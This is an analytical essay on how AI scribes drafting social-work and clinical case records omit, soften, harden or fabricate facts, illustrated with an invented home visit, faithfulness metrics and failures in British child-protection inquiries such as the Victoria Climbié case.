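# Omissions, softened wording and fabrications in AI-drafted case records, and their effect on later risk judgments

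## Faithfulness, case records and later risk judgments

A case record is the body of notes, statements, summaries and chronologies that an agency keeps about a person and consults later. Social workers, doctors, police officers and asylum caseworkers keep such records. The people who rely on them often had no part in the events recorded. A duty social worker deciding whether a child can stay at home may know the family only from what colleagues have filed.

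Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to write new text in response to an input, now draft some of this material. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites an estimate that around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe. Britain's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building such a tool for English councils. According to its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), housing officers will get it first, and children's social care is among the services that could follow.

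A draft can leave out a fact, soften it, state it more firmly than the speaker did, or include something nobody said. Many of these errors are harmless. An error is consequential if it could change a later decision about risk, and recognising one requires knowing how the draft was produced and what to compare it with.

### From conversation to record

AI scribes draft notes from recorded conversations. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) divides medical scribes into a speech recogniser, which transcribes the audio and labels who spoke, and a language model, which turns the labelled transcript into a structured note. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the longer process used in one adult social care department. Staff record conversations on a council device, a commercial recogniser transcribes the audio, and an OpenAI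 model writes a summary. The practitioner reviews the transcript, amends the text and pastes it into Eclipse, the council's case management system, where it informs assessments, care planning and follow-up.

Parker asked whether note-taking will narrow to spoken information and lose body language, silences and movement. If a worker notices a bruise but does not mention it aloud, the recording does not contain it, and the model has no basis for including it in the draft. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) allows for such gaps when scoring medical notes. It sorts the facts in a clinician's own note by whether the transcript supports them, and counts an omission as the model's failure only when the transcript supports the missing fact.

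Speech recognition also adds errors. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, mixed background noise into 272 simulated consultations and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. The system dropped the "don't" from a patient's "I don't see that larger circular rash" and changed two hours of intense pain to two days. For a patient with a sore ankle, it added a sentence about taking metformin, a diabetes drug, that nobody had spoken. Word error rate counts a lost "um" the same as a lost "not", so it doesn't measure how serious each error is. Mild, steady noise raised it by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes that an automated grader rated unsafe, from 13.6% with clean audio.

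When a model drafts a record, it selects and rewords what was said. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* likens a scribe to another clinician in the room more than to a stenographer. The error types in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for judging summaries of dialogue, include missed turns, distorted viewpoints and statements credited to the wrong speaker. Users' feedback in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) also describes notes that confused patients with their caregivers or failed to show that a caregiver's account was only a report. Such errors are serious in family work, where a father's "I never hit him" becomes a finding that nobody hit the boy if the record doesn't attribute the statement to the father.

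Many tools also fit the draft to a form. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* describes the British government's Minute tool, which produces summaries in the formats that public servants need, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* mentions tools that format documents for existing public-sector systems. When a form has a set heading, a tool can fill it with content that does not belong there. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the three produced physical-examination findings for telephone calls. On one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note included an examination section that presented the patient's description of a rash as if the clinician had seen it.

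The worker then reviews the draft. This is the last point at which someone who was present compares it with the event and can still add observations that went unspoken. Reviews vary a good deal in thoroughness. In CELCIS's 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the researcher Oliver Bruff reported that some social workers check line by line, while others take two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting.

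Once filed, the note becomes a source for chronologies, handovers and assessments, sometimes through a summarisation tool. A chronology that reproduces the note perfectly will also repeat its omissions, and checking the chronology against the note will not reveal them.

### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between a draft and its source, meaning the conversation, transcript, notes or evidence it comes from. A draft can be faithful without being true. Suppose a mother tells a social worker that her partner has moved out, but he has not. The note "Mother reports that her partner has moved out" is faithful, even though her report is false. If the note says only "Partner has moved out", it leaves out the word "reports", which would warn a reader to check.

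Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction for machine-written summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Their annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles and marked whatever the article did not support. They then judged whether the summaries were true, and could use Wikipedia and Google to check. In one example, an article on the race for London mayor never gives the year of the election. A model added "2016", which was true but unfaithful to the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when background knowledge supports them. That position suits news better than case records, because an election date can be looked up and what a child said in a kitchen cannot.

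They called unsupported content hallucination and divided it into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the source, as when a summary of the same article described Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, as a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the source, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac. Later definitions are tighter. In *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), intrinsic content contradicts the source, and extrinsic content is anything a reader cannot verify from it. If an article reports an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contradicts the article, while a sentence about a flood has no basis in it. The 2020 definition of intrinsic hallucination is a little wider, since it includes the Khan error even though the article did not say whether he had once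 been mayor.

The summarisers of 2020 were far weaker than current models, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. The distinction between statements that contradict the transcript and statements that it doesn't support has lasted because a checker can refute a contradiction with one line of the transcript, but has to read the whole transcript to establish that a statement has no support.

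### An invented home visit

In this invented visit, a social worker calls on a mother and her five-month-old son, and an AI scribe records the conversation. All ten facts in the table were spoken aloud, so they are in the transcript. The grades critical, supporting and peripheral come from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated checking. The numerical weights are invented.

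| Fact in the source | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The baby has a small bruise on his left cheek; his mother does not know how he got it and wonders about the cot bars | Critical | 10 |
| He cannot yet roll or crawl | Supporting | 3 |
| The mother's partner moved back in two weeks ago | Supporting | 3 |
| The mother says the baby is feeding well | Supporting | 3 |
| His weight at last week's clinic was normal | Supporting | 3 |
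| The mother is sleeping badly | Peripheral | 1 |
| The grandmother helps on Wednesdays | Peripheral | 1 |
| The kitchen tap leaks | Peripheral | 1 |
| The mother hopes to go back to work in spring | Peripheral | 1 |
| The next visit is on Thursday | Peripheral | 1 |

An omission is a fact that the source establishes but the draft leaves out. Here the note might cover the feeding, the tap and the grandmother but not mention the bruise.

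Softening keeps a fact but makes it sound less serious than the source does: "a small mark on his cheek".

Hardening turns a doubtful or partial statement into a definite one. Fox and colleagues found it in notes by human clinicians, where "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a firm diagnosis. In the invented visit, a hardened note would read "bruise from the cot bars". This makes the baby look safer because it omits the mother's uncertainty about the cause, which was itself a reason for worry.

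A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports. "The GP has examined the bruise" would be a fabrication because nobody mentioned a GP. "He is crawling" would be one too, and it also contradicts the transcript.

### Two ratios

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by breaking both texts into short single statements and counting. Precision runs from the draft to the source, and coverage (many papers call it recall) runs from the source to the draft:

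$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the draft that the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the draft}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant source facts that the draft contains}}{\text{all relevant source facts}}$$

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) applies the same two criteria, under the names factual grounding and completeness, to notes drafted from medical conversations. Automated metrics use the same kind of count.

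Suppose the scribe's draft of the home visit records nine of the ten facts correctly but omits the bruise. Precision is 9/9, or 100%, because all nine statements have support. Coverage is 9/10, or 90%. Both scores are high, and they would be the same if the draft had kept the bruise and omitted the leaking tap.

Severity weights separate the two drafts. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give the general form, in which each fact $f$ counts in proportion to its importance $w_f$:

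$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ in the draft}} w_f}{\sum_{\text{all relevant } f} w_f}$$

Their importance score combines a fact's relevance to a question with how central it is to the topic. For a case record, the natural weight is the harm that could follow if the fact were left out. The weights in the table total 27 points. A draft that omits the bruise keeps 17 points (63%), and one that omits the tap keeps 26 (96%).

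| Draft of the invented visit | Precision | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the bruise | 100% | 90% | 63% |
| Drops the leaking tap | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Contains only the date of the next visit | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| Keeps all ten facts and adds a GP's examination | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The one-sentence draft shows why precision alone is a poor guide, because a tool can score perfectly by writing almost nothing. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this effect in explanations of Formula 1 race strategy, a subject chosen because timing data provide a complete list of the facts an explanation should contain. Among six models writing in Portuguese, the most precise had support for 89% of its claims but covered only 46% of the relevant facts, and it ranked last when the score combined precision and coverage. When five models were told to state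 every supportable fact, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

A home visit has no timing data, so someone has to list the facts, and the scores depend on how they do it. If the bruise and the mother's uncertainty about its cause count as two facts, the visit has eleven facts, and the draft that omits both covers 82% of them. The list also has to come from the transcript. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by human clinicians against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so those notes can't serve as the reference for scoring.

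Grading the importance of details is even less reliable. When two models did this without written criteria, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). With a written rubric it was 0.662, but the two runs used different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference. In the invented visit, a grader might reasonably call the partner's return critical as well, and the draft without the bruise would then score 71% instead of 63%.

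All three measures can miss softened wording. If the transcript mentions a bruise and the draft says "a small mark on his cheek", the transcript supports the draft, because a bruise is a mark, and a lenient checker will count the fact as present. The draft then scores 100% on all three measures. To catch the change, the checker also has to judge whether the wording conveys the same seriousness.

### The reader who was not there

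The social worker who made the visit can compare the draft with memory, but a colleague who opens the file eight months later has only the note. In Newcastle, the supplier deletes recordings, transcripts and summaries within 120 days, so later readers cannot check the note against the original conversation unless a worker has saved the transcript separately.

An omission is harder for that reader to find than a fabrication. If a note includes a fabricated GP's examination, someone can ring the surgery to check. If it omits a bruise, the reader has no statement to query, and because the note is fluent and covers feeding, weight and household, they could easily assume that the child had no injuries.

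Experiments suggest that people seldom look for such gaps. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a scenario, with some receiving all the information and others about half. Those given less information assumed they had enough. Because the scenario was hypothetical and participants had no professional duty to probe it, the result applies only loosely to social workers. Research on consumers points the same way, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that a cue about missing information can correct the error. A compulsory heading for injuries would be such a cue, because an empty box is easier to notice than a missing sentence. However, the telephone consultations show that a drafting model may fill the box without evidence.

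### Decisions that turn on one fact

How much an omission matters depends on how the decision is made. If a worker weighs many facts together, losing one usually changes the judgment a little, and the share of facts the record includes is a fair guide to how much the omissions matter. Some risk decisions instead have a threshold that a single fact can meet. Surrey SCP's *Bruising in babies and children*, the procedure of Surrey's local child-safeguarding partnership, calls for an urgent referral to children's social care if a baby who cannot yet move independently has a bruise or suspicious mark, "however small", unless there is a clear, consistent and adequate explanation. This is because such babies rarely injure themselves. Rotherham SCP's *Bruising or injury in Non-Independently Mobile Babies and Children* puts accidental bruising in this group at under 1%.

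The full transcript of the invented visit meets Surrey's test because the baby is immobile and has a bruise that his mother can't explain. If the note omits the bruise, nothing in it calls for a referral. Two other small errors could have the same result even if the note includes the bruise. "He is crawling" would take him out of the group that the procedure covers, and "bruise from the cot bars" would supply an explanation that a hurried reader may accept as adequate. Softening is less certain to change the outcome, because the procedure covers suspicious marks as well as bruises. It could still do so, because nothing in the softened sentence suggests that the mark is suspicious.

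A complete note is still not enough. Rotherham's procedure also requires staff to interpret a bruise alongside the child's history and the carers' explanation. The Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Not making a referral after bruising to non-mobile babies* describes a GP who saw bruising on a child's face and asked the parents about it, but no referral followed. The GP at least knew about the bruising and could have acted on it, which a reader of the draft that omits the bruise could not do.

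## Record-keeping failures found by child protection inquiries

Case records were missing important facts long before language models drafted any of them. The fullest evidence comes from British inquiries into the deaths of children already known to social services. The inquiry reports quote the notes, letters and faxes that passed between agencies, so readers can often trace a fact from the person who observed it to the person who made a decision without knowing it.

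*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) gives by far the most detail. In 1999, when Victoria was seven, she lived in London with her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, who called her Anna. Staff thought Kouao was her mother. Kouao and Carl John Manning, whose flat they lived in, murdered Victoria. She died on 25 February 2000, and the pathologist recorded 128 separate injuries. By then, four social services departments, two police child protection teams and two hospitals had dealt with her.

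### The letter about scabies

On 14 July 1999 the daughter of Victoria's childminder took her to the Central Middlesex Hospital. Dr Ekundayo Ajayi-Obe, a paediatric registrar, wrote about seven pages of notes. She recorded scars all over Victoria's body, the newest about two days old and the oldest possibly months old, along with infected cuts on the fingers, bloodshot eyes and a pungent smell. She also marked the injuries on a body map. She strongly suspected deliberate harm and telephoned Brent Social Services, and the hospital faxed them her map and report. Brent and the police placed Victoria under police protection that afternoon to stop Kouao removing her.

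That evening the consultant, Dr Ruby Schwartz, examined Victoria and diagnosed scabies, an itchy skin infestation. Ajayi-Obe had gone off duty, and the two doctors did not discuss the case. Schwartz accepted at the inquiry that scabies could not explain every mark, and attributed the others to old insect bites or knocks in play. A second registrar wrote up the examination in a third of a page, which included the words "no child protection concerns". She also asked for a skin swab and a dermatologist's opinion, but nobody obtained either.

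The next morning Dr Charlotte Dempster, a locum working a single shift, was the only doctor on the ward. Her information came from that note and a verbal handover. She spoke to Brent by telephone, and Brent wanted the diagnosis in writing. Her letter stated that "it has been decided that her scratch marks are all due to scabies", and continued, "Thus it is no longer a child protection issue." The letter also mentioned the family's homelessness and Victoria's lack of a school place, but not Ajayi-Obe's findings.

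The word "all" overstates the consultant's certainty, because she did not think that scabies explained everything and the tests were still outstanding. "Scratch marks" softens what the registrar had charted as scars and cuts, and implies a harmless cause. The record omits the differing ages of the scars, the smell, and Kouao's request that the childminder keep Victoria "for good".

But the letter was largely faithful to the ward-round note. It changed "No child protection concerns" to "no longer a child protection issue", which is a fair paraphrase. Schwartz told the inquiry that she had remained worried about other forms of abuse, and the registrar who took the note thought she should have written "no physical abuse issues". Laming was not persuaded that the note misrepresented what Schwartz had said at the time. He accepted that Victoria had scabies, but found that she also had visible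 signs of physical abuse, which Schwartz failed to recognise. The original mistake was therefore clinical, but the paperwork made it much harder to correct because the diagnosis was passed on without the evidence against it.

### What Brent did with the diagnosis

Brent's senior social worker wrote in her note of the telephone call that Victoria "possibly has scabies", then rang the police. The officer who took her call remembered hearing very clearly that all the injuries came from scabies, so the word "possibly" was lost in one conversation. The police lifted their protection at 10.40am, before any police officer or social worker had seen Victoria.

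The team manager agreed to drop the section 47 inquiry, the investigation that the Children Act 1989 requires when a child may be at risk of significant harm. In her closure note she wrote that the marks "are noted to be eczema" and cited Dempster's letter, which contains nothing about eczema. Her claim is a fabrication in the sense used here, though Laming attributed it to carelessness, and it made the case look even less serious. Brent relabelled Victoria a "child in need", with housing as the main issue.

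Brent had received Ajayi-Obe's report the previous afternoon, and the referral form had "please see fax" written on it. The social worker said she never saw the pages. The manager said she learned of them in 2001, found them hard to read, and would not have changed her mind if she could have read them.

Brent also held a referral from 18 June about Victoria, made after someone had seen her with cuts and bruises. A computer entry on 15 July linked the two referrals by number, but nobody followed the link. Brent had given Victoria five supposedly unique identifiers across its paper files and two computer systems. The social worker told the inquiry that knowing of an earlier child protection referral would have changed her approach entirely. This was a failure of retrieval rather than an omission, because the earlier referral was on file.

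Brent closed the case on 3 September with the entry "Client referred to Ealing". Neither council's papers contain a proper record of the transfer.

### A second hospital

Ten days after the first admission, Kouao brought Victoria to the North Middlesex Hospital with scalds to her head and face. Kouao said the girl had poured hot water over herself to relieve the itching. Dr Simone Forlee, the junior doctor who saw them, thought the pattern of burns did not fit this explanation. She also suspected that someone had coached Victoria in what to say, and she noticed little warmth between Victoria and Kouao. None of this went on the child protection forms. Forlee explained that doctors at her level had instructions to record what people told them and not to interpret it.

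Forlee rang Haringey's out-of-hours social worker that night. The social worker wrote "It appeared to be an accident" and ended the note with "NFA", for no further action. The note went into a filing cabinet. Forlee denied saying that the injury looked accidental, and on her own form she had ticked a box asking to await further information. If her account is right, the social worker recorded a doctor's uncertainty as a finding. Laming could not establish what was said, because the hospital had kept no record of the call.

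Over the next few days several nurses bathed Victoria. They later described marks that looked like bites and blows from a belt buckle, and one that looked as if someone had pressed a heated object into her skin. At the time, one of them wrote that Victoria was "sore all over her body". A reader of this clearly softened entry would learn that she was in discomfort, but nothing about who might have caused it.

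The information that staff did write down was scattered across the hospital notes, a folder of child protection forms, a critical incident log, a book of minutes from the psychosocial meeting and a ward allocation book. A hospital photographer took clear pictures of the injuries on 29 July, but nobody looked at them until after Victoria's death. The doctors treating her never saw the Central Middlesex notes, although Forlee had a "vague idea" that Victoria had recently been a patient there.

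Haringey took over the case and held a strategy meeting on 28 July that produced 18 recommendations. Lisa Arthurworrey, the social worker who then received the file, copied 11 of them into her contact sheets. Some of the missing items were for other people to do, but at least four were hers: to get the skeletal X-ray reports, to check with the Central Middlesex Hospital, to find out more about scabies, and to carry out a full investigation and assessment, which was the purpose of the whole list.

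On 3 August Arthurworrey asked the hospital to send any concerns it had. A nurse faxed some child protection forms and a handwritten chronology. The chronology described the "master and servant" manner between Kouao and Victoria, the clothes and treats that Kouao never brought, and an evening when Victoria ate five bowls of cereal. It did not mention suspected physical abuse. The invented home-visit note similarly included the leaking tap and omitted the bruise, but several of the facts in the chronology were important too. On the telephone, the nurse had mentioned old injuries that appeared non-accidental, and Arthurworrey wrote that down. When Arthurworrey rang the consultant, Dr Mary Rossiter, to clarify, Rossiter may have played down the physical abuse because she wanted to stress emotional abuse, which social services had been slow to take seriously in the past.

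Arthurworrey and a police officer interviewed Victoria for less than half an hour on 6 August and concluded that the scald was probably an accident. That morning a junior doctor had written in the notes that there would be a home visit, then "? D/C [discharge] after that if it is safe". The nurse in charge read this query as a decision to discharge Victoria. She and a colleague also wrongly believed that the visit had happened. The police officer had refused to enter the home because she might catch scabies. Kouao collected Victoria that evening.

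Three days later Rossiter dictated a discharge summary. It mentioned possible beating with looped wire and was the clearest written statement so far that someone was abusing Victoria. It also recorded a reassuring event that never took place, a home visit by social services to assess risk.

### The letter's second use

Haringey asked the Central Middlesex Hospital for its records, but the faxed pages did not reach Arthurworrey until 12 August. Dempster's letter was on the first page, and Ajayi-Obe's report was among the pages behind it. Arthurworrey read the letter and flicked through the rest, which she found very difficult to make out. She said her manager did much the same and remarked that "it is obvious that we made the right decision". From then on they treated it as a family support case. Laming pointed out that a diagnosis made on 14 July could not explain injuries that Victoria might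 have suffered between the two admissions.

Rossiter pursued the matter through a Haringey child protection adviser, who replied on 19 October. The adviser had checked with Arthurworrey and wrote that Schwartz had already investigated the looped-wire marks and "confirmed that the marks on Anna were due to scabies". Schwartz had never given an opinion on what the second hospital found. Rossiter wrote "we disagreed" beside the paragraph and took it no further. She told the inquiry that she had run out of steam. No health professional had anything more to do with Victoria until the evening before she died.

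| Document | What went wrong | Type | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's letter | "All" marks due to scabies; scars of different ages and signs of neglect missing | Hardening, softening and omission | Brent closed its inquiry; Haringey later moved to family support |
| Brent's closure note | Eczema in place of scabies | Fabrication | Brent passed the case back to its duty team as a child in need |
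| Ajayi-Obe's faxed report | The people deciding did not read it | Failure to retrieve | The scabies letter stood unchallenged in both councils |
| Nursing notes | "Sore all over her body" for suspected bites and belt marks | Softening | Haringey got no clear written account of the injuries |
| Nurse's fax to Haringey | Behaviour and appetite, but no suspected physical abuse | Omission | Haringey judged the scald accidental and agreed to discharge |
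| Adviser's letter of October | Scabies "confirmed" for marks described at a later admission | Hardening | Rossiter gave up the argument |

### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson

Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, aged six, died in Solihull in June 2020, and Star Hobson, aged 16 months, died in Bradford that September. In each case, a parent's partner murdered the child. The national review, *Child Protection in England* (2022), found that photographs of bruising to Arthur did not reach the multi-agency safeguarding hub, the team in which police, health and social care staff pool what they know about a referral. The hub therefore lacked evidence that is harder to soften than a written description. The failure resembles that of the unread fax in Brent, except that the fax was already among the decision-makers' papers.

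Relatives of both children had also raised the alarm. Police and social workers did not properly investigate their concerns about physical abuse, according to review findings quoted by RCPCH, the professional body for children's doctors. BBC News' *Star Hobson and Arthur Labinjo-Hughes* quotes the reviewers as saying that professionals treated the families as "disregarded and not taken sufficiently seriously". This has the same effect as softening the wording of a record. Even if a note sets out a grandparent's allegation in full, the next reader can discount it because of who made it.

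### Sara Sharif

Sara Sharif was ten when her father, Urfan Sharif, and her stepmother, Beinash Batool, killed her in August 2023. The local safeguarding partnership commissioned a review from independent authors once the criminal proceedings had ended (Surrey County Council, 2025). The review was published in November 2025.

The most important fact in Sara Sharif's case was her father's history as "a serial perpetrator of domestic abuse". Woking News & Mail's *Safeguarding report exposes catalogue of failings before Sara Sharif's murder* reported the review's finding that almost every professional involved had overlooked or underestimated this history. Part of the problem was failing to retrieve the history, and part was softening it. Both make a later injury easier to explain away, because a bruise is more suspicious in a household with a known history of violence.

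Professionals noted bruising on Sara Sharif in June 2022, and in March 2023 her school made a referral, which received an amber rating. Epsom and Ewell Times' *Sara Sharif murder report on Surrey services* (2025) quotes the review's criticism that staff did not triangulate information, meaning that they did not test one account against others, even though the explanations for the bruising were inconsistent. Such an inconsistency appears only when someone compares the explanations, so a summary that keeps only the latest one will remove it.

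When Sara was a baby, social workers first wanted the family court to remove her from her parents, but the plan changed after the initial hearings. They felt that the views of the children's guardian, the court-appointed expert who represents the child's interests, "took precedence". Local Government Lawyer's *Where children's guardian and social workers have opposing views, difference of opinion* reports that the review proposed giving the judge a summary of the points on which the two differ. Laming had recommended something similar for doctors, after Schwartz's opinion displaced Ajayi-Obe's without the two discussing it. In both cases, a reader needed to know that a competent person had disagreed.

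*Council staff visited wrong house before Sara Sharif's murder* (Eichler, 2025) reports that staff attempting a visit on 7 August 2023 went to the wrong address. They planned a follow-up for September, but Sara died in August.

The Victoria Climbié Foundation's *VCF Response to Child Safeguarding Practice Review for Sara Sharif* (2025) objects to using the "hidden" child to explain deaths like Sara's. Services had known Sara throughout her life, and the foundation complains that, repeatedly, "children whose injuries are seen and documented are not protected". On this view, better documentation would change little unless agencies used the powers they already have. The Climbié papers partly support that. Brent's manager said she would have made the same decision with the body map in front of her, but the social worker under her said that one earlier referral would have changed everything.

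### Softening in the official vocabulary

Wording can make abuse sound less serious even when nobody misreports it. In January 2025 the Prime Minister and Home Secretary commissioned Baroness Casey to audit how the country deals with groups of men who sexually exploit children. Her *National Audit on Group-based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* drew on more than 100 prosecutions, reviews, inquiries and initiatives, according to ADCS's *Full briefing on the Casey Audit into Group-Based Child Sexual Exploitation* (2025). In her foreword, quoted in Claughton's *Baroness Casey Audit on Group Based Child Sexual Exploitation and Government Response* (2025), Casey calls the official term for this abuse "sanitised" and writes that it stands for "multiple sexual assaults committed against children by multiple men".

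Her complaint is about the name of a category, and it does not establish how often workers softened entries in children's files. But it identifies a problem that checking a draft against the worker's notes would miss, because the notes may already contain the term. The ADCS briefing adds that perpetrators manipulate children to "create the illusion of consent". A note that calls a man a girl's boyfriend may therefore repeat her exact word and still hide what he is doing. Attributing the word to her, as in "she describes him as her boyfriend", would help.

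A report's summary can also soften its findings. In 1999 two national bodies reviewed Haringey's social services. The main text of their report contained substantial criticism of children's services, and the council's response listed 40 action points on practice. But the report's headlines were encouraging, and the chief executive and leading councillors relied on them. Laming thought a better balanced report would have included the deficiencies in its summary and conclusions.

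### Cases chosen because they ended badly

One objection to relying on inquiries is that they examine only disasters. According to Southwark Safeguarding Children Partnership, a review must follow when a child has died or suffered serious harm and someone knows or suspects abuse or neglect. Inquiries don't examine files that have the same defects but no such outcome.

Reviewers who read only the files of children who died cannot tell whether a serious omission is a rare and dangerous fault or a common one. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 10,000 case files, that ten of the children die, and that reviewers find a serious omission in nine of those ten files. If 5,000 of all the files contain such an omission, a child whose file has one faces a 0.18% risk of death (9 in 5,000). If only 100 files contain one, the risk is 9%. Reviewers would find omissions in nine of the ten files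 in either case.

Hindsight biases inquiries, because people who know how a case ended examine the documents more closely and remember more. Laming acknowledged the closer scrutiny in general terms and encountered the problem with memory directly. Nurses at the North Middlesex described alarming injuries in oral evidence that they had not written down in 1999. They denied that Victoria's death had influenced their memories. Laming did not think they were trying to mislead him, but he based his account, as far as possible, on documents from the time.

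An omission leaves nothing in the document, so the evidence for it usually has to come from memory, which hindsight distorts most. The belt-buckle marks have independent support, because a hospital social worker's note of 27 July 1999 records Forlee mentioning them, and the body maps and photographs date from the same week. Forlee's suspicion that someone had coached Victoria has no such support, and she first wrote it down in her statement to the inquiry.

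The objection does mean that these reports cannot supply an error rate or show that any one missing fact caused a death. They are better evidence of how an error passes from one agency to another, since one well-documented case is enough to establish that a locum's letter can lead two councils to treat a question as settled. Laming also heard evidence about routine practice, which does not depend on the outcome of one case. Brent took an average of three weeks to log a new referral. Staff at the Central Middlesex did not normally record who had decided to discharge a child. An internal review of another Haringey office, two months after Victoria's death, found that workers were failing to record investigations. But these services came to attention because of a scandal, so they may have been worse than most.

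Reder and Duncan (2004), in *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report*, argued that earlier inquiries had already identified needs in training, practice and resourcing that nobody had adequately met. Similar findings twenty years apart make it unlikely that the failures in Victoria's records were a one-off. But these cases were all examined because they led to an inquiry, so the recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks of how common such failures are in other cases.

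### What a faithful drafting tool would have changed

Services of the same kind now use AI scribes and summarisation tools, and a faithful one could have prevented some of these failures. The eczema error would probably not have occurred, because a closure note drafted from Dempster's letter would have kept the word "scabies". A tool with good coverage would have carried over all 18 of the strategy meeting's recommendations. Recordings could have settled what Forlee told Haringey and what Dempster told Brent. A scribe at the ward handover might also have recorded some of the observations that staff at the North Middlesex said they had passed on verbally. A typed report would have removed the excuse, given by three people in two councils, that the faxed pages were hard to read.

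AI drafting would not have prevented other errors. The October letter about looped wire apparently matched what Arthurworrey had told the adviser. An AI scribe could have recorded what nurses saw in the bath only if they had said it aloud near a microphone. The photographs would still have gone to the wrong office, and a drafting tool without access to Brent's database would not have followed the link to the June referral.

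If an AI tool had drafted Dempster's letter from the ward-round note alone, a faithful draft would have said much the same as the original, and checking it against the note would have found no error. A tool that had the whole hospital file and covered it well would have reported the scars of different ages alongside the scabies diagnosis, and Brent could have seen that the scars did not fit it. Even with the whole file, a tool that resolved conflicts in favour of the latest and most senior opinion would again have left out the registrar's findings. Laming recommended that no later appraisal should count as complete until it had addressed and documented every earlier concern about deliberate harm. An AI summary could follow the same rule by listing each injury with its explanation, or stating that none was recorded.

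Human records are also a poor standard for judging the tools. Laming concluded that hospital staff had left far more useful information out of Victoria's notes than they had put in. A tool that only matched those notes would be no safeguard, and an evaluation that used them as the reference would label the belt-buckle marks unsupported if a draft included them. The clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues checked have the same weakness. Some of the human records were good, however. Ajayi-Obe's were thorough, and the hospital social worker's file notes were so clear that the inquiry relied heavily on them to reconstruct what the hospital had said. Averaging the quality of records across such a file would hide the difference between seven careful pages and the short letter that replaced them.

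## AI scribes in English and Scottish social work

Councils now use AI scribes for the kinds of conversation that went wrong in the Climbié case. Stephen Morgan, service director for social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, told the CELCIS webinar that staff there record initial referral discussions, child planning meetings, supervision sessions and talks with children about school. They use Magic Notes, made by Beam. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 English authorities have piloted it. Other councils use Microsoft Copilot, and established suppliers of social care software are developing their own scribes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian policy charity CARE, gives a count of 85 local authorities using such tools, which it attributes to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

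The Institute published its study of AI scribes, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the webinar that most interviewees were social workers who used the tools in adults' or children's services. The team also spoke to managers who bought or evaluated the tools, and to experts from industry and universities. Some other accounts describe all 39 interviewees as social workers.

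### Errors that workers noticed

One AI scribe's draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had "at no point" talked about it. The social worker, quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, caught the fabrication while checking the draft. CARE writes of erroneous warnings "in official records", but in the case Bruff described, the worker removed the passage before the note reached the council's system.

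The published accounts do not give the cause. The error may have arisen in transcription. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools use language models to fill gaps left by poor audio or silence. Such a tool might invent an answer during a long pause after a question about someone's mood. Alternatively, the transcript may have been accurate and the drafting model may have added a meaning it did not support. If a client says "I can't go on like this" about a broken lift, a model filling in a section headed "Risk to self" may report suicidal thoughts. Two commercial scribes similarly filled in an examination section after telephone calls. Comparing the recording with the transcript would show which stage failed, if the council still had the recording.

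Another worker said that the transcriptions often included "gibberish". The speech recogniser probably produces it, since current language models rarely write nonsense unprompted. Background noise and people talking over each other are likely causes, and research cited by Meers and colleagues found recognition less accurate for some accents, dialects and speech disorders. Readers can easily spot gibberish, but if the drafting model turns a garbled passage into a fluent sentence, they lose the only sign that the recording failed there.

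One interviewee had seen a child's file that included wrong names and someone talking about their cat, after a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. A recogniser can transcribe a name wrongly, and a drafting model can attach the right name to the wrong person. The cat may have been small talk that the recogniser transcribed correctly and the drafting model should have dropped. Bruff gave a similar but more worrying example, in which a draft mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. It isn't clear from his account whether the draft left out the arguments or only buried them among minor details.

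Workers also disliked the wording. Several found it "very academic and very formal", and one called the way her tool referred to children "horrific". Bruff attributed this to the text the models were trained on. These examples do not show that the wording made anyone's needs sound less serious. Researchers at the LSE have tested for that effect separately in summaries of care records.

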